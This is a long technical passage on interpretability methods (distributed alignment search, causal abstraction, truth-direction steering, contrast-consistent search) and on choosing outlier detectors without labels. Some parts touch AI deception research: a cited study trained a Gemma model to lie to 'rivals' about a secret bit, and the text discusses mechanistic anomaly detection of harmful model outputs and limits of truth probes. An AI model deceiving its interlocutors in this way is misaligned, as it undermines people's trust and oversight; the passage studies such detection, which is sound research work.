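Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in the toy network, and that nobody has a definition of the true mechanistic explanation. In GPT-2, though, the alternative description would mix separate components (an MLP and the attention heads that carry the signal) and require strong contributions inside the MLP that cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with a stronger effect using an MLP with random weights. This seems like good evidence for their side, because a direction that exists in a random layer is weak evidence of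 what the trained layer does.

The dispute matters a lot if the goal is to explain an answer the model gave on its own, but hardly at all if the goal is only to control the model, since the patch has the same effect either way.

The positions have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" and suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

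### Any network, any algorithm

DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, which compares a network with an algorithm that has named intermediate variables. For the name task, one variable could record whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A researcher sets this variable to the value it would have for another input, notes the algorithm's new answer, and makes the corresponding change inside the network. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every such change, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The share of changes for which the answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

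To know what the corresponding change is, one needs an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. Some of these, $z^{(1)}$, stand for the variable, and $z^{(2)}$ are the rest. The changed activation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(z^{(1)}_{\text{source}},\; z^{(2)}_{\text{base}}\right), \qquad z = \phi(h).$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the same as patching a subspace. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

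1. The inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough structure to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers changes that insert values some real input would produce. Roughly, it holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. The second condition ensures that an activation identifies its input, so the map can recognise each combination of base and source. The third ensures that some activation gives the algorithm's answer, so the map can send the combination there. The fifth condition is necessary because, when nothing is swapped, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the network gives its ordinary answer.

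In practice, even the fifth condition seems unnecessary. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors trained nonlinear maps between the ABAB/ABBA algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

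However, a nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names it hadn't seen in training. Tests on new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its examples. They don't solve the earlier problem, because the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues tested still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Requiring $\phi$ to be linear blocks the lookup table, but it assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If a linear map fails, the network may lack the variable or encode it nonlinearly. Using a more flexible map to rule out the second possibility makes a match less informative, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps' better behaviour on Pythia makes linear encoding more plausible, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

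*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some outside support for the assumption. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. This support is weaker if researchers mostly search with linear methods.

Even linear maps can produce spurious features. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that makes verbs agree with the subject's number. A neuron is added that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and connects to nothing. A direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction makes it look as though gender controls the verb, so that "the woman next to the counter" should take "are". The model normally uses the number direction, unlike the dormant direction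 in the earlier example. The paper reports that DAS found such features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Random controls for patching

A patch can also change the output simply because almost any change would. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* controlled for this in a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings that option prices imply. The researchers could specify in advance what the network might represent, because the quantities that matter in option pricing are well known.

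The SAE did well by the usual standards. Five families of concepts were stable across seeds: moneyness (how an option's exercise price compares with the current market price), the market price itself, interest rates, and the earlier skew and curvature of the volatility curve. Probes on the SAE's latents also predicted four quantities unrelated to moneyness on held-out data, with $R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.49 (1 is a perfect prediction).

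The researchers then compared the effect of patching each latent with that of patching other latents chosen at random. Moneyness had an effect 4.49 times its baseline, while the average effect for every other family was no larger than that of random latents. The researchers also patched pairs of latents and found that the interaction between moneyness and earlier skew was stronger than expected from 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). Skew may therefore matter in combination with moneyness, even though it showed no special effect alone.

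The paper concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes and those a model uses are different sets. The results support this distinction, but the model may still use a latent that fails this control. The control tests whether a latent's effect is larger than that of a typical latent, and typical latents may have real effects too. If a network spreads its computation evenly over many features, all of them could fail.

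The right control depends on what else might explain the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches in random vectors instead of activations from a real run, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Neither control would detect the illusion in GPT-2. DAS searches for a direction with a large effect, so its direction should have a much larger effect than random ones whether or not the model normally uses it.

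### Steering along truth directions

In latent knowledge elicitation, the claim to test is that some direction encodes whether the model takes a statement to be true. In 2023, Li and colleagues shifted activations along such directions to make a model's answers more truthful. Marks and Tegmark used similar interventions to make models treat false statements as true and vice versa. A common recipe takes the average activation on true statements, $\mu_T$, subtracts the average on false ones, $\mu_F$, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

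$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_T - \mu_F)$$

More recent work has found large effects. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth directions switched the model's label between "True" and "False" in almost all cases, except for the Qwen model. The researchers detected switches by matching the output text. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth directions specific to one domain influenced behaviour more than a general truth direction did. The effect was larger when the model was already confident. The paper interprets this to mean that steering strengthens correct knowledge the model already has and doesn't turn wrong answers into right ones.

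These results show that the directions can influence answers, but a direction for saying "true" would also switch labels from "False" to "True". So would a direction for agreeing with the user, if the user believes the statement. To separate these possibilities, one can change the question or the user's opinion. The table gives the answer that should become more likely if a researcher pushes the activation in the positive direction:

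| Question and user's opinion | If the direction encodes truth | If it encodes saying "yes" | If it encodes agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the statement true?" The user thinks it is. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Is the statement false?" The user thinks it is true. | No | Yes | No |
| "Is the statement true?" The user thinks it is false. | Yes | Yes | No |

An experiment that uses only the first row can't distinguish the three. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives Llama 3 8B several false sentences followed by an unfinished one, steers the model, and measures the probability of the correct last word. The test doesn't use the word "true", and a general tendency to say "true" or "yes" wouldn't raise that probability.

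The way researchers find the direction can introduce the same ambiguity. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be tracking either. On a Gemma model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, ranking them almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the answer the model should give would. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit was still decodable. But the bit appears in the prompt, so these probes may only have found a copy of it.

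Jayabahu studied what probes measure, not what the model uses, but the game suggests a steering test. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation towards 1 while the model is talking to a rival. If the direction encodes the true bit and the model uses it to work out its lie, the model should become more likely to answer 0. If the direction encodes the answer the model is about to give, the model should become more likely to answer 1. With an ally, whom the model tells the truth, both explanations predict 1, so the test can't distinguish them.

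A direction may carry information about truth even if steering along it has no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports layers in a LLaMA model and a Gemma model where steering with the difference between class averages didn't have the intended effect. The model may use the information from elsewhere, or may not use it to produce the answer being tested.

A direction could also pass every test in the table without encoding what the model believes. It might track what a careful reviewer would conclude, like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues imagined. Pushing the model's activations along that direction would then make the model treat the statement as true, regardless of what the user thinks or how the question is worded.

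## Choosing an outlier detector when no outliers are labelled

A researcher who suspects that a network uses some direction can change that direction and run the network again, but people who look for outliers such as fraudulent payments usually can't rerun whatever produced their data. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025) describes a project that ran several detectors on US federal spending records. The Treasury had not labelled any outliers, so there was no way to measure what share of the outliers the detectors had found, and no reliable way to choose the detectors' settings.

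Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same difficulty, with activations in place of payments, and it borrows some of its detectors from this older field.

### Two detectors that disagree

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the data, allowing for how the data spread out. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, the distance of a point $x$ is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

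The inverse covariance shrinks distances in directions where the data vary a lot and stretches them where the data vary little. If two columns usually rise together, a point that is high in one and low in the other gets a large distance, even if neither value is extreme.

Local outlier factor (LOF) ignores the overall average and compares each point with its neighbours. It has one main setting, the number of neighbours $k$, and works as follows:

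1. For each point $o$, it finds the distance $d_k(o)$ to the $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. It measures how far $x$ is from each of its own $k$ neighbours, but never counts a neighbour $o$ as closer than $d_k(o)$. This gives $r(x,o) = \max(d_k(o), \|x-o\|)$, which keeps tiny gaps inside a cluster from causing erratic scores.
3. It takes the local density $\rho(x)$ to be 1 divided by the average of these distances.
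4. It divides the average density of the neighbours by the density of $x$:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

A score near 1 means that $x$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions. A score well above 1 means that $x$ is more isolated than they are.

In a set of nine points, four form a tight square with corners at (±1, ±1), four form a loose square with corners at (20, ±5) and (30, ±5), and one lies between the squares at (8, 0). The mean is (12, 0), the sample variance is 171.5 horizontally and 13 vertically, and the covariance is zero. The point at (8, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of $4/\sqrt{171.5}$, or about 0.31, which is the smallest in the set.

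With $k = 2$, LOF ranks the point at (8, 0) first. Each corner of the tight square has two neighbours at a distance of 2, so its density is 1/2. In the loose square the distances are 10 and the density is 1/10. All eight corners have the same density as their neighbours, so they score exactly 1. The two nearest neighbours of (8, 0) are corners of the tight square, each about 7.07 away, so the point's density is 0.141. Its score is 0.5/0.141, or 3.54.

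| Point | Mahalanobis distance | LOF, $k=2$ | LOF, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, ±1) | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| (1, ±1) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| (8, 0) | 0.31 | 3.54 | 0.97 |
| (20, ±5) | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| (30, ±5) | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Raising $k$ from 2 to 4 reverses LOF's result. Each corner has only three other points in its square, so its fourth neighbour lies outside it, and the point at (8, 0) no longer looks isolated by comparison. LOF and Mahalanobis distance now rank the same two points highest.

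A trusted set of normal points would change the answer again. If the tight square were known to be normal, and the mean and covariance were computed from its four points alone, the Mahalanobis distance of (8, 0) would rise from 0.31 to 6.9, and every point in the loose square would be even more anomalous.

### Rare points and points that matter

None of these rankings is a mistake, because the example doesn't specify what the analyst wants to find. Suppose each of the nine points is a patch that the software company's model has reviewed. A patch in a programming language that the company hardly uses is rare but probably harmless. A patch that adds a security hole in the company's usual style may look ordinary. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that what counts as an anomaly depends on the application, so no detector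 can be best for every application.

Benchmarks need labels to score detectors, so a common method is to take a classification dataset, call one class normal and treat the others as anomalies. Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 756 datasets roughly this way in *From Zero to Hero*. They took the largest class as normal and thinned out the rest until anomalies made up between 5% and 20% of the data.

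This procedure defines an anomaly as a member of another class, so a detector loses points for flagging a bizarre data-entry error in the normal class. Ding and colleagues also dropped datasets in which anomalies could not be separated from normal rows. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes cases where the problem doesn't show up in the available columns.

They built another collection of 690 datasets from tables whose own labels include words such as "fraud" or "defect", and they consider these anomalies more realistic. A detector's ranking can depend heavily on the benchmark. DeepSVDD, a neural-network detector, had an average rank of 9.81 among 12 methods on ADBench, the standard collection of 57 datasets, and 5.97 on the fraud-and-defect collection. But it also did much better on the relabelled classes, with an average rank of 6.43, so relabelling alone doesn't explain the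 difference.

Röchner and colleagues show that a detector can do well on average and still be unable to detect some kinds of outlier. Their detector counts how many of a point's values fall in the lowest or highest 5% of their columns. On ADBench it ranked second of five methods, ahead of three established ones, though the differences weren't statistically significant. But it can't detect an outlier in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of that outlier's values is extreme.

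### Seven ways to choose without labels

Someone with a new dataset and no labels still has to pick a detector and its settings. *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether any label-free criterion could do this. The researchers combined eight detectors with various settings to get 297 candidate models and ran them all on 39 datasets. Each criterion picked one model per dataset, and the researchers used the labels only afterwards, to score the choice.

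Three families of criteria judge each model by itself. One checks whether a model's scores fall into two well-separated groups. The Xie–Beni index, for example, divides the spread within the groups by the distance between their centres:

$$\text{XB} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{out}} (s_j - c_{\text{out}})^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{in}} (s_j - c_{\text{in}})^2}{n\,(c_{\text{out}} - c_{\text{in}})^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of point $j$, $c_{\text{out}}$ and $c_{\text{in}}$ are the average scores of the supposed outliers and the rest, and $n$ is the number of points. Lower values of the criterion are better. Ma and colleagues even used the actual number of outliers to compute it. The criterion depends only on the scores, so a model that assigned 0 or 1 at random would look good.

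Mass-volume and excess-mass curves, another stand-alone approach, favour models that give most points very similar scores. IREOS uses the data as well as the scores. It trains a classifier to separate each point from all the others and favours models that give high scores to points that are easy to separate. IREOS took more than 16 days to run on the largest dataset, which had about 50,000 points.

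The other four families use agreement between models:

- UDR favours a detector whose rankings stay similar when its settings change.
- ModelCentrality picks the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.
- HITS, originally a method for ranking web pages, trusts a model more if it gives high scores to points that other trusted models also score highly.
- An ensemble method averages a selected group of models and picks the one closest to that average.

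UDR and ModelCentrality come from research on disentanglement, where Locatello and colleagues had found no way to identify good models without labels. UDR's premise fits outlier detection badly. In the nine-point example, LOF gave opposite answers for $k=2$ and $k=4$, yet either setting might be right for some purpose.

Ma and colleagues compared the criteria with a random choice and with isolation forest. This popular detector splits the data at random values and gives higher outlier scores to points that take fewer splits to isolate. They mainly measured performance by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve.

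| How the model was chosen | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| At random from the 297 | 0.342 |
| Stand-alone criteria | 0.322 to 0.354 |
| Agreement criteria | 0.371 to 0.404 |
| Always isolation forest | 0.399 |

Measured by average precision, no stand-alone criterion was significantly better than choosing a model at random, though IREOS was when measured by AUROC. The agreement criteria all did better than random choice, but none was significantly better than isolation forest on average precision. Because the criteria require training all 297 models first, Ma and colleagues concluded that none of them would be useful in practice.

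The comparison with isolation forest is slightly unfair to the criteria. Ma and colleagues describe this baseline as isolation forest with default settings, but its score is the average over all 81 settings in the pool. More importantly, they used it because it had the best average of the eight detectors on these same datasets, which they knew from the labels. An analyst who had settled on LOF instead would have averaged 0.277, and the agreement criteria would have looked very good. (Isolation forest was already widely regarded as a strong detector, so an analyst might well have picked it anyway.)

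Isolation forests, the best detector, made up 27% of the models in the pool, which may also have helped the agreement criteria. These criteria score a model higher when it resembles the rest of the pool, so they could favour isolation forests just because there were so many of them.

The datasets are a further reason for caution. In eight of the 39, more than 30% of the points count as outliers. In one of these, on heart disease, the share is 44%, so the patients counted as outliers aren't rare. The Pima diabetes data appear twice, with the same number of rows and columns and the same share of outliers, so the 39 tests aren't fully independent.

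A better criterion for choosing a detector could have improved results considerably. Isolation forest did only about as well as the 84th best model on each dataset, and some other type of detector beat it on 28 of the 39.

### Borrowing labels from other datasets

Ma and colleagues circulated their main finding in 2021 in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, and later tests mostly support it. In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025) evaluated 70 variants of 20 automated methods on time series from nine domains. More than half of the variants did not beat a random choice of detector, and 75% did worse than always using the detector that was best overall. Röchner and colleagues also describe the benefit of existing selection methods as limited.

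One approach is to use labels from other datasets. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2021) introduced MetaOD, a program that learns from many labelled datasets which detectors do well on which kinds of data, then recommends one for a new dataset without labels. The old datasets stand in for the new one, so the method depends on how closely they resemble it.

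Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Over Training*, measured how much this matters using 870 time series and 32 detectors. Their own method finds the labelled series most similar to a new one and picks the detector with the best average score on them. The score is a version of the area under the precision–recall curve designed for time series, and higher is better.

When the labelled collection included series from the same domain as the new series, the new method scored 0.74 and the best earlier method that learned from labelled series scored 0.69. The best label-free selector, which plants artificial anomalies in the new series and chooses a detector that finds them, scored 0.40. When the researchers removed all series in that domain from the labelled collection, the scores of the two methods that use labels fell to 0.59 and 0.50.

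Borrowed labels help, but they lose some of their value in a new domain. An analyst can check whether a new series looks like the old ones, but it is harder to check whether its anomalies look like the old anomalies, because nobody has labelled them.

Averaging the scores of all 32 detectors can also work better than choosing one. The average reached 0.64 without any labels, far above the best label-free selector, though it takes more compute.

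Ding and colleagues offer another way to avoid choosing a detector. They trained a network, OUTFORMER, on 1.5 million artificial datasets with planted outliers, and it scores the points in a new dataset without further training. On more than 1,500 real datasets, it matched the best existing detectors by AUROC and beat all of them by area under the precision–recall curve. However, it needs a trusted set of purely normal points to compare against.

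Its success suggests that training on planted outliers can help prepare a detector for real ones, but their variety matters. Ding and colleagues trained an earlier model only on outliers with values pushed towards the extremes. It had an AUROC of 0.923 on new datasets with the same kind of outlier, but 0.646 on datasets where the outliers broke the causal relationships between columns.

Label-free selection may work better in narrower settings. In particle physics, *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2025) reports that a criterion called ARGOS reliably selected the most sensitive detector, including when used to tune settings and choose input features. The paper focuses on weakly supervised detectors, which typically learn to tell collision data from a reference sample of ordinary background events, a kind of sample that an auditor with a table of payments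 doesn't have.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

The agreement criteria in Ma and colleagues' study beat random choice. For detectors that give a yes or no, we can say exactly when agreement is evidence of accuracy.

Suppose one detector is right with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, on outliers and normal points alike, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

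$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

$$2a - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Each bracket on the right is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two detectors give one equation with two unknowns, so their agreement rate can't determine their accuracies. An agreement rate of 0.74 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or from accuracies of about 0.85 each.

Three detectors provide three equations. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of points, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of $2a-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

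$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8 or −0.8, and A's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.9, the other equations give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. If it is 0.1, they give 0.2 and 0.3. Agreement between the detectors can't rule out that all three have their answers reversed, and probes for truth have the same ambiguity. Assuming that the detectors are better than guessing is usually enough to choose between the two solutions.

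The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often have to evaluate a test without a perfect test to compare it with. In 1979, Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* applied it to anaesthetists judging how fit patients were for surgery. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's true category and uses it to estimate each anaesthetist's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

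Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates if doctors use them in two populations. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, which supply three independent frequencies per population, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: how common the disease is in each population, and two error rates for each test, one for sick people and one for healthy people. The method works only if the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent.

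Separate error rates for the two classes are essential when outliers are rare. If three detectors each flag a random 1% of points, any two agree on about 98% of points, because both leave almost everything unflagged. The simple formula would give each an accuracy of 99%, although each detects only 1% of the outliers. With separate error rates, an analyst would notice that the detectors flag the same points no more often than chance predicts.

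### How shared errors reward bad detectors

Independence is harder to secure. Suppose three detectors all follow the same flawed rule, such as "flag whatever is rare", and the rule is right 60% of the time on both classes. Each detector departs from the rule at random on 5% of points. Each one's true accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.59. Two detectors agree whenever both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. From that agreement rate, the formula estimates each detector's accuracy as 0.95.

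If we add a detector that is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others, it agrees with each of them on only 57.2% of points. The same calculation then gives it an estimated accuracy of 58%.

| Detector | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that share a rule | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| The independent one | 0.90 | 0.58 |

A criterion like ModelCentrality would rank the good detector last. The inferred numbers are each detector's exact rate of agreement with the shared rule. The calculation finds whatever yes-or-no property would make the detectors' errors independent, and here that property is whether a point is rare, not whether it matters. Detectors fitted to the activations of one language model could share errors in the same way.

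A fourth detector makes it possible to test the independence assumption, because there are then six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. Writing $c_{ij}$ for $2a-1$ between detectors $i$ and $j$, independent errors imply

$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24} = c_{14}\,c_{23}.$$

The four detectors in the table pass this test. All three products equal 0.81 × 0.144 because the detectors' errors relative to the shared rule are independent.

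Adding a second good detector, with errors independent of the other detectors' errors, would expose the problem. The two good detectors would agree on 82% of points, but if their inferred accuracies of 0.58 were correct, they would agree on only about 51%. This mismatch would show that the pool contains two groups tracking different things, but not which group is tracking the outliers that matter. Labelling even ten of the points on which the groups disagree would almost always identify the right group, since a good detector is right on about 86% of the points where it disagrees with a bad one.

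## Finding truth by logical consistency

Without labels, an analyst can compare several outlier detectors with one another. A researcher testing a truth probe can also compare the probe's answers to a statement and its negation, which should be opposite. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on little more than this rule, without using labels or the model's output.

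### How contrast-consistent search works

For a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), runs the model on both, and stores the activations at the last token.
2. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the clearest difference between the two versions would be the word at the end.
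3. They train a probe $p$ to minimise a loss averaged over all the questions.
4. To answer a question, they average $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and predict "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The loss for one question is

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 achieves this without distinguishing anything, so the second term, for confidence, adds a penalty of 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 makes the confidence term zero, but its consistency term is 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of only 0.01.

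Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, topic classification, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models and omits the sixth, T0, which had seen nine of the ten datasets in training. Zero-shot prompting means asking the model directly, without examples. Calibration moves the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. The PCA method skips the CCS loss and uses the direction along which the differences $x^+ - x^-$ vary most.

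| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% |
| Zero-shot prompting, calibrated | 67.2% |
| PCA on the differences | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

Whether CCS works when the model's output is wrong matters more than a gain of four points. To test this, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on its encoder activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were robust to the absurd answers, and using correct answers instead had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the strange prompt rather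 than from imitating falsehoods. The team had no way to test models that lie deliberately.

A test on product reviews gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's output. Burns and colleagues set up a model called DeBERTa so that its output would be nearly useless. CCS was still 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the output.

### Which side is true

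A truth probe and a probe that gives the opposite outputs have the same loss. For example, outputs of 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.1 for "Are cats mammals? No" have the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups, and someone has to decide which group gets the answer "yes".

Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses the labels and turns an accuracy of 40% into 60%. A classifier that flipped a coin for each of 400 questions would average about 52% under this rule.

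A few labelled questions would usually be enough to determine a probe's orientation. If the probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over eleven labelled questions picks the correct one about 93% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. They present this as possible in principle, since the model must be able to evaluate compound statements and the probe must work on them.

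### Every yes-or-no feature passes

Choosing the orientation wouldn't help if the two groups had nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss permits this. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. The probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ answers every question according to $h$, and both terms of its loss are zero:

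$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

Four questions are enough to see the problem. The probe in the last column tracks whether the question mentions an animal.

| Question | True? | Mentions an animal? | Truth probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Animal probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
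| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Oslo in Spain? | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes have zero loss. The same is true for all 16 ways of answering the four questions.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. It takes any probe and any rule $h$, and replaces $p$ with $1-p$ on the questions where the probe's answer differs from $h$. The new probe follows $h$ and has the same loss as the old one. (This holds for a corrected loss. The original has a slight bias towards low outputs, so that a probe forced to output one constant would do best with 0.4.)

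Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem for disentanglement. The solution CCS finds could depend on details such as the optimiser, the model or the prompt.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether CCS finds such solutions in practice, mostly using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. Many identified the random word perfectly, but accuracy on the reviews' sentiment was around chance. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, also picked up the random word.

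Real datasets seldom contain anything so crude, so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and, before the final answer, gave her randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means all learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

This doesn't show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match. If Alice says "positive", the version ending in "positive" matches and the other doesn't, which satisfies the consistency rule.

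Another experiment made simple matching harder by leaving Alice's answer to the final question unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text. The prompt's earlier examples described Alice as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while most did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for companies too.

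The effects depended on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was further trained to follow instructions, was more resistant to the random words. With this model, the methods reliably picked up Alice's stated opinion only after it was repeated several times, and accuracy remained high when the opinion was only implied.

Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affect accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt but better when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Someone without labels has no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

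### Why a probe for "banana" has a low loss

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the random-word result looked impossible. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that detected "banana" would give them the same output and have a high consistency loss. The critic asked how training on that loss could produce such a probe.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of the random word and the label. Let $s$ be 1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let $b$ be 1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and let $t$ be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. If each random word and each kind of review appears equally often, normalisation affects four possible directions as follows:

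| What the direction encodes | Value in $x^+$ | Value in $x^-$ | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, $s$ | 1 | −1 | 0 in both |
| The random word, $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | The same in both, so it fails |
| The word combined with the label, $bs$ | $b$ | $-b$ | Opposite, so it passes |
| The review combined with the label, $ts$ | $t$ | $-t$ | Opposite, so it passes |

The last row is what CCS should find, since $ts$ is 1 exactly when the label fits the review. The row above it has the same form, so a normalisation step that removed every combination with the label would also remove the intended answer.

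The reply depends on the model having a direction for $bs$, a combination with no obvious use. The critic thought this very unlikely and ran experiments on Llama-2-13B to disprove it, but the results supported the author. In one experiment, half the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, even after centring had removed the direct trace of "not". After the critic shuffled the model's weights, probes did no better on this task than a simple rule would. The results greatly weakened the original objection, although nobody could fully explain them and Llama is a different model from Chinchilla.

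The theorem shows that bad probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. The paper acknowledges this gap, but responds that its experiments did find some bad probes and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge and little else.

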